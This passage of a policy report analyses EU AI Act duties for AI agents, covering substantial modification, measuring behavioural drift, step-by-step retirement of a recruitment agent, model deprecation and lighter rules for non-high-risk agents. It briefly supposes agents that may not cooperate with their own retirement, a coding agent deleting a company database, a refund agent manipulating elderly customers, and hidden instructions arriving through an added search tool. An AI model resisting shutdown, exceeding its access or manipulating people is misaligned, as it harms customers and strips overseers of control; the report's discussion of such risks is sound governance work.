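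| What did the change do? | It altered the product's functions, type or performance, *and* it changed the hazard or increased the risk | It affected compliance *or* modified the intended purpose |
| Must the product reach the market again? | Yes, someone must make it available or put it into service | No, continued use by the same deployer is enough |

The main difference is in the second row. Under the Act, a new purpose is enough to require a new assessment even if nobody shows that the risk has increased, whereas the Blue Guide also requires a different hazard or a higher risk. The provider of a high-risk agent has to follow the Act but can use the Blue Guide to help interpret it, for instance by treating software updates that do not affect compliance as maintenance.

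Nannini and colleagues argue that the Blue Guide's test does not fit agents, because its drafters had separate software updates in mind. An agent's memory changes a little every day, with no update and no new sale. The missing sale is not a problem under the Act, but the Act still refers to "a change" and does not specify when many small changes become a substantial one.

### Five changes to the recruitment agent

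Suppose the software firm assessed its agent for ranking outside applicants for shop jobs.

| Change | Is a new assessment necessary? | How clear is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Use for promotion decisions | Yes, unless the firm assessed this use from the start | Clear |
| Added tool | Usually, if it brings in new data or functions that the firm did not plan for | Fairly clear |
| Rewritten instruction | It depends on what the instruction does to the rankings | Clear only in extreme cases |
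| New version of the model | It depends on the firm's plan and the test results | Disputed |
| Accumulated memory | Not if the firm planned for it and the effects stay within set limits | Disputed |

Schnurr describes a retailer whose HR department reconfigures a hiring system to evaluate its own employees for promotion and gives it their performance reviews and attendance records. Annex III lists recruitment and promotion as distinct uses, and Schnurr thinks a move from one listed use to another can be assumed to be substantial. The answer is less clear if the retailer extends the system from shop jobs to all its vacancies, because that is still recruitment. If the system ranks accountants much less accurately than shop assistants, the extension probably affects compliance anyway.

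**Adding a web search tool** that looks up applicants online would let the agent judge people on information that the firm's tests never covered. It would also give attackers another place to hide instructions. According to Schnurr, draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, treats new routes of attack as a sign of substantial modification. But replacing one calendar service with another that has the same permissions would rarely require a new assessment.

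The length of an edit to an agent's instructions is a poor guide to whether the agent needs a new assessment. A firm can rewrite a whole page about email formatting without affecting compliance, but adding the single sentence "prefer applicants with unbroken employment" could disadvantage parents. The effect of "give more weight to recent experience" is harder to judge without testing. Schnurr raises a similar doubt about an employer that changes the scoring weights through the vendor's settings page. The vendor clearly expected someone to use the settings, but that counts against needing a new assessment only if the vendor also assessed the range of values they allow.

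Schnurr leaves open whether a new model requires a new assessment and makes the answer depend on what the initial assessment anticipated. The firm can foresee replacing its model twice a year, but it cannot assess a model that does not exist yet. On a strict reading, every new model is therefore unforeseen. On a more generous reading, a replacement is foreseen if the firm assessed the conditions for it, such as the tests the new model must pass.

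The generous reading is more convincing if the plan limits the changes it allows. Without limits, a provider could write "we may replace any component" and never have to assess its agent again. The exception for learning also covers changes whose details are unknown at launch, but only if the provider has determined their scope.

According to Nannini and colleagues, remembering something within one session, choosing from a documented set of tools or looking up a document is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it. Retraining the model on data from use may be one unless the original assessment covered it. Memory that lasts between sessions and gradually shifts the agent's behaviour is the hardest to classify.

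If the recruitment agent stores which shortlists recruiters accepted, it may start to favour applicants who resemble earlier hires. This shift happens gradually, without anyone modifying the agent, and its rankings may be unfair for months before the firm notices.

A change to another system can also make an agent's results worse. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses an AI system to score patients' risk before surgery, and a second system uses those scores to decide when to alert ward staff. A planned update improves the scores but changes their distribution, so the alerts become less reliable. The update may not be a substantial modification of the first system, and nobody has modified the second. The Act's test applies to changes to a single system, so it may not cover a problem caused by how two systems interact.

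### Controls that make the question answerable

The software firm can answer these questions only if it knows what changed and how the agent behaved before. It needs six controls.

1. **Versioned snapshots.** The firm records the exact model version, instructions, tools, permissions and memory at launch, at regular intervals and before each planned change.
2. **A behavioural baseline.** It runs the assessed version on a fixed set of applications and keeps the results.
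3. **Repeat tests.** It runs the same set several times after each change, and on a schedule in case something changed without notice.
4. **Thresholds.** It decides in advance how far each result may move.
5. **A recorded decision.** A named person writes down whether the change is a substantial modification, and why.
6. **Rollback.** The firm can return to the last version that passed.

Suppose the firm wants to install a new model and gets these results:

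| Test | Assessed version | Limit | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is wrong about a required licence | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Top ten changes when only an applicant's name changes | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Agent cannot read a file | 2% | 3% | 2% |

The new model is better at checking licences but more sensitive to names, which could indicate discrimination. The firm should not install it as a planned update. The firm can keep the old model, adjust the instructions until the new model passes, or carry out a new assessment, which the new model must also pass. Separate limits matter because an average error rate would have hidden the problem.

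The firm should compare each version with the one it originally assessed, not only with the previous one. Otherwise, ten updates could each move a result by half a percentage point without any looking important. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether small updates have together become a substantial modification, but warns about the extra work. With a fixed baseline, such a check would take the firm little effort.

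Trying a new version on a few customers first is good engineering practice, but its legal status is uncertain. Schnurr explains that an authority could see such a trial either as research or as deployment of the modified system, which might already require a new assessment. It is safer to run the new version alongside the old one and show its rankings only to the firm's testers.

Snapshots of an agent's memory contain applicants' personal data. Spain's data protection authority, whose guidance Nannini and colleagues summarise, wants agents' memory kept separate between users and purposes, with strict retention periods and a way to erase a person's data. If an applicant has the right to erasure, the firm must remove the data from old snapshots too. The firm may then be unable to replay the agent's earlier work exactly, so the baseline should use invented applicants where possible.

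Rolling back an agent does not reverse the changes it has made to records or recall the messages it has sent. Rollback may also be impossible if the model provider has withdrawn the old model. Restoring an earlier copy of the agent's memory can delete useful facts recorded since, such as an applicant's decision to withdraw. The firm has to add these back before the agent resumes work.

### Measuring behavioural drift

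An agent can give different answers to the same question by chance, so one unusual answer is not evidence of behavioural drift. To measure drift, an organisation compares many recent answers with the baseline and checks whether the difference lasts and is larger than normal variation. Nannini and colleagues warn that without a replayable record of the agent's tools, memory and rules, a provider cannot tell drift from chance.

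The software firm could run its test applications once with the agent's current memory and once with the memory it had at launch. If only the rankings produced with the current memory have shifted, memory is the likely cause. If both sets have shifted, the model or a tool has probably changed.

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes a broader measure for teams of agents, the Agent Stability Index (ASI). It combines twelve measures in four groups, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability:

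| Group | Weight | Examples of what it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency (*C*) | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent questions |
| Tool use (*T*) | 0.25 | Which tools the agents choose, and in what order |
| Coordination (*I*) | 0.25 | How often agents agree, and how smoothly they hand over tasks |
| Behavioural boundaries (*B*) | 0.20 | New kinds of error, and how often people have to intervene |

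ASI = 0.30*C* + 0.25*T* + 0.25*I* + 0.20*B*

Each letter stands for the average of three measures. The first 20 interactions form the baseline, and the index covers the latest 50. Rath counts a team as drifting if the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

Suppose a team's tool use changes sharply, so that *T* falls to 0.5 while the other groups stay at 0.9. The index is then 0.27 + 0.125 + 0.225 + 0.18 = 0.80, which does not trigger an alarm. An organisation should therefore also track each group's score separately. None of the twelve measures tests for fairness, so a recruitment agent could gradually rank women lower while its index barely changed.

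Rath applied the index to 847 workflows in business automation, financial analysis and compliance monitoring. The workflows had a median of 127 interactions and covered 3 to 18 months of use. The index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. By 500 interactions, drift had affected 53.2% of the financial systems and 31.8% of the business automation systems. Teams that had drifted completed 50.6% of their tasks successfully, compared with 87.3% for stable ones.

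Rath simulated all of these workflows, although Nannini and colleagues call the study empirical. The results show what happens under Rath's assumptions about how agents behave, not how often real agents drift. The simulation was modelled on GPT-4 and Claude 3 systems, which are now well out of date. Some findings are also partly circular. Rath reports that people intervene about three times as often in drifting systems, but the number of interventions is part of the index that defines drift.

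The study is more useful as a source of methods to test. Rath simulated three remedies:

- Summarising old interactions and removing irrelevant ones reduced drift by 51.9%.
- Sending work to stable agents, and resetting unstable ones to their original instructions with an empty history, reduced it by 63.0%.
- Showing agents examples of their early behaviour reduced it by 70.4%.

All three measures together reduced drift by 81.5% but needed 23% more computing. In the simulation, tests of fewer than 50 turns caught only a quarter of the eventual drift. Even if the real-world figure is quite different, a provider whose agent keeps its memory for months should not rely only on short tests.

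### Can an agent with untraceable drift comply?

In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues concluded that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. Their argument has three steps:

1. The provider must be able to show that the agent meets the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and must keep checking this after launch.
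2. To do so, it must be able to tell whether the agent still behaves within the limits of its conformity assessment.
3. If the drift is untraceable, the provider cannot tell.

The first step is sound. Accuracy and robustness must last throughout the system's life, and the duty to monitor continues after launch.

The second is mostly right, but the Act requires an agent to keep meeting the requirements, not to keep behaving in the same way. The software firm might not know why its agent has started reading CVs in a different order, yet still be able to show that the agent's errors and treatment of different groups remain within the limits. Strict permissions also help, because they rule out some harmful actions however the agent's behaviour changes. The firm still needs to detect drift that affects compliance.

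The third step is true by definition, so the conclusion depends on how many agents have this kind of drift. Nannini and colleagues think the problem is widespread, because providers lack validated methods for evaluating agents, especially teams of agents. But they describe a minimum set of controls that could close this gap: versioned snapshots, continuous monitoring against the baseline, automatic alerts and a procedure for deciding whether a change is substantial. Their argument therefore rules out adaptive agents only if they lack adequate controls.

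They also described this as the current legal position, which was premature because the high-risk requirements do not apply to uses such as recruitment until December 2027. Until then, these requirements do not stop a firm from selling a recruitment agent whose drift it cannot trace. An agent in service by that date can stay exempt for longer, unless its design changes significantly.

Schnurr takes the opposing view that a provider can assess adaptation in advance. In Schnurr's reading, the exception for learning covers changes in performance caused by users' feedback or the agent's surroundings, as long as the provider anticipated them and they stay within the limits of the risk assessment. Schnurr also warns that a very broad definition of substantial modification would discourage companies from improving their systems. This argument is reasonable, since an employer is not safer with an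 old model that makes more mistakes, although companies that frequently update their products have an obvious interest in it.

Under both views, planned, tested adaptation is acceptable. They differ on behaviour that nobody predicted, such as an agent combining two permitted tools in a new way. A provider cannot list every combination before launch, but it can limit the results, for example by setting a maximum error rate and blocking certain actions. This approach works for a recruitment agent with a fixed set of tools and regular tests, particularly if the firm clears the agent's memory after each vacancy. It is much less convincing for an agent that finds new tools by itself and remembers everything, because the provider does not know which results to test.

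## How is an agent retired?

An organisation retires an agent by stopping its work, dealing with unfinished tasks, removing its access and deciding which records to keep. Switching off the model is not enough, because the agent's accounts, scheduled jobs and stored data remain in other systems. The AI Act contains no general duty to decommission an agent, but it regulates parts of the process, including recalls, orders from authorities and how long a provider must keep its documentation.

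### What triggers retirement

The reason for retiring an agent largely determines how much time the organisation has.

| Trigger | Who decides | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| The task ends | The agent's owner | As long as the organisation likes |
| The risk becomes unacceptable | The owner or the provider | None, so the agent stops first and the tidying up comes later |
| The owner leaves and has no successor | The owner's manager | A period set in advance, such as 30 days |
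| The model provider withdraws the model | The model provider | Often 60 days or more |
| An authority orders a recall for non-compliance | A market surveillance authority or the AI Office | At most 15 working days under Article 79 |

The owner's departure is the easiest of these to miss because the agent keeps working. A sensible rule is for the IT department to suspend the agent if nobody has taken it over by the end of the period. Suspension blocks the agent's access but keeps its set-up and data, so a new owner can still restart it.

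### Retiring the recruitment agent step by step

Suppose an employer is replacing its recruitment agent and chooses 30 June 2031 as the last day. It has 140 open applications.

1. **Stop new tasks.** New applications go to a recruiter instead of the agent. The agent keeps its accounts for now, because it may need them to finish its work.
2. **Finish, reverse or hand over open tasks.** The employer sorts the 140 applications by how far the agent has got with them, as the next table shows.
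3. **Shut down sub-agents and scheduled jobs.** A nightly job may re-rank candidates, and another may send a reminder the day before each interview. Someone has to take over the reminders for interviews in July.
4. **Revoke every credential.** This includes the agent's own account, its keys and tokens, and any permission that a recruiter gave it to use a personal calendar. If another program shares one of the keys, the employer has to give that program a new one first.
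5. **Disconnect the tools.** Nannini and colleagues list the usual connections of a recruitment agent as the applicant tracking system, the calendar, email and the internal HR database. The employer should also remove connections in the other direction, such as a rule in the tracking system that calls the agent whenever a CV arrives.
6. **Settle what happens to memory and data.** The employer deletes what it no longer needs and sets a deletion date for the rest.
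7. **Preserve records.** The logs, the final instructions and a list of completed retirement steps go somewhere that does not depend on the agent's software.
8. **Tell users and dependent systems.** Recruiters need to know who does the agent's work now. An onboarding program that waits for the agent's list of new employees would otherwise wait forever.
9. **Verify that nothing still runs.** The IT department tries the old credentials, which should fail, and watches the logs for at least one full cycle of the longest schedule. A job that runs once a month will not show up in a week.

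| State of the application | Number | What the employer does |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet ranked | 80 | A recruiter or the new agent assesses it |
| Ranked, but no approved shortlist | 41 | The recruiter discards the ranking if anyone else will assess applicants for the same job |
| Interview booked | 12 | The recruiter takes over the calendar entry, since closing the agent's account may cancel it |
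| Rejection approved, email still waiting | 7 | The recruiter sends or cancels the email before the account closes |

The second row matters for fairness. If the old agent ranked half the applicants for a job and the new one ranks the rest, their scores are not comparable. The employer should either let the old agent finish ranking the applicants or have all of them assessed again.

When the risk is urgent, the order of the steps changes. If the agent is sending applicants' details to strangers, the employer revokes its credentials immediately, then copies its memory and settings as evidence and handles the 140 applications by hand.

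People or separate software should retire the agent, without relying on it to close its own accounts or report that it has stopped. Like a stop button, retirement has to work even if the agent does not cooperate.

### Agents that nobody retires

An abandoned agent is one that stays active after people have stopped using it. This can easily happen after a pilot, such as when a department tries an agent for three months and loses interest, but nobody tells the IT department. The agent's account can still access the applicant database, and nobody reads the alerts that would reveal an intruder using the account.

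Withdrawing a model may unintentionally stop an abandoned agent that depends on it. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, any request to a retired Claude model fails, so the agent can no longer plan. However, its accounts in the employer's systems stay open, and it may keep working if a developer set it to switch to another model after an error.

An organisation can look for abandoned agents by comparing three lists: the agents in its inventory, the non-human identities in its access system, and the keys that model providers bill for. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by key and by model. A key that is still in use but belongs to no agent in the inventory needs an explanation, as does an account whose agent has made no requests for months. The export is also useful in step 9, because a retired agent's key should show no usage.

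### What the AI Act regulates

The Act does not require employers or providers to follow steps like these. Article 17 lists thirteen subjects that a provider's quality management system must cover, and retirement is not one of them. Several other provisions in the amended text from Osborne Clarke regulate parts of retirement.

| Provision | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Article 20 | The provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that does not comply | A compliant agent that nobody needs any more |
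| Article 26(5) | The deployer must suspend use if it has reason to think the system may present a risk | When use may resume, and what happens to the agent's access |
| Article 79 | The authority must require corrective action, withdrawal or recall if a risky system does not comply | How to deal with open tasks, credentials and memory |
| Article 18 | The provider must keep its documentation until ten years after launch | Logs and memory |
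| Annex VIII | The provider must keep the system's status in the EU database up to date | Whether a particular deployer has stopped using it |

The European Union's amending regulation left the wording of Articles 18, 20, 26 and 79 unchanged but postponed the application of Articles 18, 20 and 26, along with the other high-risk duties.

Withdrawal stops a system in the supply chain from reaching more customers. Recall applies to systems that customers already have, and means returning them to the provider, taking them out of service or disabling their use. If the software firm finds in 2030 that its agent ranks disabled applicants lower and cannot fix the problem, it would have to withdraw and recall the agent.

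If the agent runs on the firm's own servers, the firm can recall it within minutes by disabling it for every employer. But each employer issued the agent's calendar and email accounts, and those stay open until the employer closes them. The firm could therefore complete a recall in the legal sense while much of the decommissioning is still unfinished.

**Orders from authorities.** Under Article 79, an authority that has good reason to think an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority gives the firm at most 15 working days to act, or less where other product law sets a shorter deadline. The firm must act on every affected system it has supplied in the EU, not only those in the authority's country. If it does too little, the authority can prohibit, withdraw or recall the system.

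Article 82 also lets an authority demand measures against a high-risk agent that meets every requirement of the Act but still presents a risk. The authority sets the deadline, and the article gives no maximum.

Article 79 also covers AI systems that are not classed as high-risk. The chapter containing it and the reporting rules generally began to apply in August 2026, so an authority could already use Article 79 against an agent that presents a risk and breaches a prohibition or a transparency duty.

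**Documentation.** Article 18 requires the firm to keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents and the declaration of conformity for ten years from launch, not from retirement. For an agent launched in January 2028, that period ends in January 2038. If the agent retires in June 2031, the firm must keep the documents for about another six and a half years. If the agent were still in use in 2039, the period would already have ended. The article does not specify whether a sale to a new employer starts a new period, so the firm would be safer counting from its last sale. Member states must decide how the documents stay available if the firm goes bankrupt or closes.

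A provider's entry in the EU database must show whether the system is on the market or in service, is no longer either, or has been recalled. The same applies to systems registered as exempt under Article 6(3). The 2026 amendment deleted two other items from the shorter form used for these exempt systems but kept the status field. Public authorities that use a high-risk system make their own entries, which have no status field. If a city council stops using the recruitment agent while the firm still sells it, the database has no obvious place to record that.

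For some police uses of biometric identification, the Act requires the deployer to stop using the system and delete data. For example, if a judge or other competent authority refuses permission for a remote biometric search of recorded material, the police must stop using the system for that search immediately and delete the linked personal data.

Article 9 arguably implies a broader duty. It requires risk management throughout a system's lifecycle, and forgotten credentials are a foreseeable risk. The software firm can reduce this risk by building in a function that lists and closes all the agent's connections. It can also put the retirement steps in the instructions for use, which must describe necessary "maintenance and care measures". Employers must follow these instructions, but that duty may not bind an employer that has already stopped using the agent, since it concerns how deployers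 *use* a system. The firm should therefore repeat the steps in its contract.

### Erasing memory without destroying evidence

By June 2031, the recruitment agent's memory holds three years of notes on applicants and on recruiters' preferences. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the employer may not keep personal data longer than its purpose requires, and people have a right to have their data erased in certain cases. But the same notes may be the best evidence of why the agent ranked someone low.

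If an applicant rejected in May 2031 complains in August that the agent penalised a career break, but the employer wiped the agent's memory on 30 June, nobody can check whether the agent had learned to prefer unbroken employment. Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the agent's role in a decision that significantly affects them. It sets no deadline for asking, so the employer still has to answer requests made after retiring the agent.

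The GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions for data that a law requires an organisation to keep and for data needed in legal claims. These exceptions cover only the records needed for those purposes, so they do not justify keeping the agent's whole memory in case it proves useful. The employer should therefore set a retention period for each kind of record, based on who might need it and how long they can request it.

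| Record | When to delete it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | January 2038 at the earliest | Article 18; it should contain little personal data |
| Logs | After at least six months, and normally once the time limit for discrimination claims has passed | Articles 19 and 26(6); the limit depends on national law |
| Notes in the agent's memory | At retirement, except those relevant to a known complaint or incident | The agent no longer needs them |
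| CVs and hiring decisions | On the employer's usual schedule for recruitment files | The employer would need them without an agent too |
| Health data used to test for bias | Once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Article 4a |
| List of completed retirement steps | With the technical documentation | It shows who closed which account |

Logs must be kept for at least six months, far less than the ten years for documentation. An authority investigating in 2035 could read how the firm designed the agent but might find no record of what it did to a particular applicant.

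When the employer knows of a complaint, it can move the relevant notes to a separate store that only its legal department can open, and set a date to review whether the case is over. An authority's order to preserve data overrides the normal deletion schedule, as does an unfinished investigation of a serious incident.

The employer can also preserve evidence of the agent's behaviour without keeping anyone's data by asking the software firm, before the last day, to run the agent with its current memory on a fixed set of invented applicants. The saved results would show, for example, whether a career break lowered an otherwise identical applicant's rank. They would be much better than no evidence, although they would not explain an individual rejection and would show the agent's behaviour in June rather than in May.

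Deletion has to reach every copy. Notes from the agent's memory may also exist in backups, the firm's test snapshots, sub-agents' logs and the servers of the company that runs the CV reader. If someone used applicants' data to retrain the model, deleting the files does not remove what the model learned from them. The inventory made before launch is the best guide to where the copies are, if someone has kept it up to date.

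### When the model provider retires the model

A model provider can also withdraw the model an agent runs on while the agent's task, owner and permissions stay the same. Providers regularly withdraw older models, mainly because keeping each one available takes money and computing capacity.

| Company | Notice | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Amazon Bedrock and Google's own service for Claude set their own dates |
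| OpenAI | About six months in two cases from June 2026 | Some other shutdowns came sooner |
| Microsoft | At least 60 days for generally available models and 30 days before upgrades of preview versions, under its July 2025 terms | Shorter in an emergency |

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down an image model on 1 December. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 3 June and 30 November as the corresponding dates for Agent Builder, a product for building agents. Companies that used Agent Builder had to move their agents to another OpenAI product, which meant changing far more than the model. In an email copied on its developer forum as *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI also announced that it would remove a set of older models over three to six months, including one made for operating a computer.

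Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model at shorter notice if it finds a security or compliance problem. Under Article 93, the European Commission can also ask a model provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company whose agent depends on one model therefore needs a plan for losing it without the usual warning.

Notices can also fail to reach the right person. Anthropic emails customers who use a model through its own interface, but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. Microsoft sends notices to people with certain roles in the customer's account. If the agent's owner held one of those roles and has left, the customer may not find out until the agent stops working.

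Sixty days is little time to replace the model behind a high-risk agent. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic gave notice that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 60 days later, on 22 January 2027, and recommended Claude Opus 5.5 as the replacement. A firm running a high-risk agent on Opus 4.5 would have to repeat its tests over the Christmas holidays, adjust the agent's instructions and decide whether switching models is a substantial modification. If it is, the firm would also need a new conformity assessment before the deadline.

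Even the settings may not carry over. Claude Opus 5.5 rejects requests that change the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. A firm that had lowered it to make rankings more consistent would have to find another way to keep them consistent.

In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and Anthropic could use them to run the model again. When it retires a model, Anthropic writes a report on the model's use and interviews the model about its development and any preferences about future models. It does not promise to act on those preferences. Its reasons for the policy include research, users' attachment to particular models and the possibility, which it calls speculative,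 that models have morally relevant experiences.

Preserving a retired model does not give customers continued access to it. The exception so far is Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026. Paying users of Anthropic's chat service can still use the model, and developers can apply for access (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for other models, so a company cannot rely on keeping access to the model its agent uses after that model is retired.

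The commitment may still help with evidence. If the recruitment agent's old model matters in a discrimination case, it will still exist, which a firm can't assume if its provider has made no such promise. But the software firm would need Anthropic's permission to run it. The firm should therefore save its test results before the retirement date and ask for longer notice and access after retirement in the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires.

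Model retirements also weaken the exemption for agents in service before 2 December 2027, which lasts only until their design changes significantly. Anthropic guarantees its newest models for only about a year from release, and it retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the date in the model's identifier. Its guarantee for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, ends three weeks before the high-risk duties begin. An agent on a hosted model will probably need a new model within a year or two of that date, even if the agent's provider wants no changes. If replacing the model counts as a significant change of design, which the Act leaves open, the model provider's retirement schedule will determine when the exemption ends.

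## What governs agents that are not high-risk?

A few of the AI Act's rules still apply to an agent outside the high-risk category, as do data protection law and, depending on how its maker supplies it, EU law on product security and liability. None of these laws requires anyone to check before launch that the agent does its job correctly. Voluntary frameworks do recommend such checks, and Singapore's is the most specific about agents. A retailer can use it to build a modest set of controls for a refund agent without adopting all the high-risk requirements.

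### What the AI Act still requires

The refund agent reads complaints, looks up orders and pays customers back. Annex III does not list this use, but Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, still requires the provider to design the agent so that people are told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must be told clearly and no later than their first contact with the agent.

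A one-line notice at the top of the chat window would be enough. Email needs more care, because a message signed "Customer care" does not make it obvious that a machine wrote it. A retailer that buys the agent should also check that the notice is still there after its web designers restyle the window.

Article 50 separately requires providers to mark synthetic content, including text, in a machine-readable way where technically feasible. Nannini and colleagues mention this requirement for sales and marketing agents but not for customer service agents. Article 50 exempts tools that assist with standard editing, but an agent that writes whole replies does not obviously qualify, so its provider should not assume it is exempt.

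Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. The 2026 amendment weakened that duty. The retailer still has a practical reason to train its staff, because someone has to recognise a bad refund decision.

The Act's prohibitions also apply to every agent. If the refund agent exploited elderly customers' confusion to talk them out of large refunds, it could breach the ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities.

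### Data protection law

Almost every complaint contains personal data, so the GDPR affects more of the agent's daily work than the AI Act does. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published the most detailed official guidance on agents, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, in February 2026. The guidance does not bind authorities elsewhere, but they also apply the GDPR.

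**Before launch.** The AEPD considers that adding an agent changes at least the nature of the processing, so the retailer has to reassess the risks to customers. It also has to check that its GDPR record of processing activities is still correct. Whether the retailer needs a full data protection impact assessment depends on the processing and the type of agent, but it should review any assessment it already has.

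**In operation.** The AEPD gives the example of a customer-service agent that stores past complaints to handle similar ones better. Suppose a customer explains that a parcel of food spoiled because they were in hospital. It may help the agent to remember that it paid a full refund for spoiled food, but it does not need to remember the customer's name or hospital stay. If the memory mixes all customers' cases, a stranger might extract such details by asking a series of questions that each look harmless.

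Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it applies, the company needs one of three grounds for automating the decision, and in most cases the person can ask for human intervention. The AEPD considers whether a decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances or choices, have lasting effects, or exclude or discriminate against them. Refusing a €15 refund probably isn't significant enough, but labelling a customer a fraudster and closing their account could be. A customer might argue that refusing any refund owed by law has a legal effect, although they would still have a legal right to the money after the refusal.

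The AEPD's quick test is harder for the refund agent to pass, because the agent combines untrusted input (customers' messages), sensitive information (their orders) and unsupervised action (payments). On a strict reading, the retailer must either have a person approve the payments or keep customers' personal data away from the agent. The test is a security rule of thumb, not part of the GDPR, and the AEPD presents it as a starting point for analysis. A retailer that does not follow it should still be able to explain why.

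The AEPD wants organisations to decide when each update goes live and to be able to return to an earlier version. The agency also warns that online suppliers often change their contract terms unilaterally, so the retailer has to review those terms throughout the agent's life. It lists an agent's retirement among the things an organisation must control but gives no procedure for it.

### Product security and liability

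The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices that companies sell in the EU. It probably covers the refund agent if the vendor supplies it as a program to install. It probably does not cover the agent if the retailer only uses it through the vendor's website or built it for its own use.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027, including secure default settings and security updates throughout a support period. Manufacturers must also explain how to decommission the product securely and remove users' data. The AI Act has no equivalent requirement for retiring a system, even a high-risk one.

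The new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation from a manufacturer if a defective product injures them, damages their property or destroys data they do not use professionally. If a photo-printing company's agent wrongly closes a customer's account and deletes ten years of family pictures, the customer may have a claim against the firm that made the agent. A customer whose only loss is an unpaid €15 refund has no claim under the directive and must rely on consumer and contract law.

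The directive also helps claimants with evidence. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose what it knows, and can presume a defect if it does not comply. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that an update introduced, or for failing to supply a security update.

| Law | Launch | Operation | Change | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Build in the AI notice | Show it at first contact | Keep it after a redesign | Nothing |
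| GDPR | Legal basis, record of processing, risk assessment | Customers' rights, security, breach reports | New risk assessment, updated record | Delete data that nobody needs |
| Cyber Resilience Act, if it applies | Assess security risks, set secure defaults | Fix vulnerabilities and report exploited ones | Supply security updates | Explain secure decommissioning |
| Product liability | No separate duty | Compensation for certain harms | Liability for harmful updates | Claims possible for ten years after the product reaches the market, longer for some injuries |

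### Harms that no law addresses in advance

If the refund agent misreads a new policy and refuses 300 valid claims of about €15 each, consumer law still entitles those customers to their money. But each customer has to notice the mistake and dispute it, and many will not do that for €15. No law in the table requires the retailer to test for this error before launch or look for it afterwards.

The opposite error, paying €40,000 to people who were owed nothing, hurts only the retailer. The retailer cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive, which protects only natural persons, so it depends on its contract with the vendor for any compensation.

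A coding agent that deletes a software company's main database can do far more damage. If the database holds personal data, the GDPR requires appropriate security, including protection against accidental loss. If it holds only product designs, none of the four laws obliges the company to restrict the agent's access, so any restriction depends on the company's own interest in keeping the designs.

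### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government launched a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. The current version appears to be 1.5, dated 20 May 2026, which is also the version covered in a law firm's July note, Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

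The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. IMDA starts with factors that make a mistake more harmful, such as access to sensitive data and irreversible actions, and factors that make one more likely, such as a complex task or contact with outside systems. If the risk is too high, the organisation can narrow the agent's permissions or use ordinary software with fixed rules instead.

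IMDA recommends testing an agent on whole tasks before launch, including which tools it calls and in what order, and then rolling it out gradually. A company can start by limiting who uses the agent, which tools it can call or which systems it can reach. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, restricted all three when it introduced coding agents in October 2025. Only its own developers could use them, only on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools.

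While an agent is operating, IMDA wants a person to approve sensitive actions. It names payments as an example of irreversible actions that may need approval, but elsewhere describes set-ups that require approval only for payments above a set amount. It also recommends blocking an agent's actions by default if the approval system fails or the supervisor is unreachable.

IMDA advises companies to decide in advance what triggers a review: a new model, a changed tool, worse results, a new business context or a new law. It recommends a light check for small edits to instructions and a full review for a new model. A critical change that affects high-stakes decisions can require an immediate new risk assessment.

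There is little advice on retiring agents. Organisations should remove identities they no longer need and have a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline. IMDA adds that staff may forget how to do a job once an agent has taken it over, so organisations should maintain those skills in case the agent becomes unavailable.

IMDA's case studies show that companies can put this into practice, but they are mostly the companies' own accounts and rarely include error rates. The most useful case study for a refund agent is about Dayos, an automation company that replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of tickets alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes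 a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but does not report how often the agent gets a ticket wrong.

### NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, before agents were common. Under its four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), an organisation sets responsibilities, describes what the system is for and whom it affects, tests for risks, and decides what to do about them. The framework includes safe decommissioning among the outcomes an organisation should aim for, so it is more explicit about retirement than Singapore's, but it does not explain how to close an agent's accounts.

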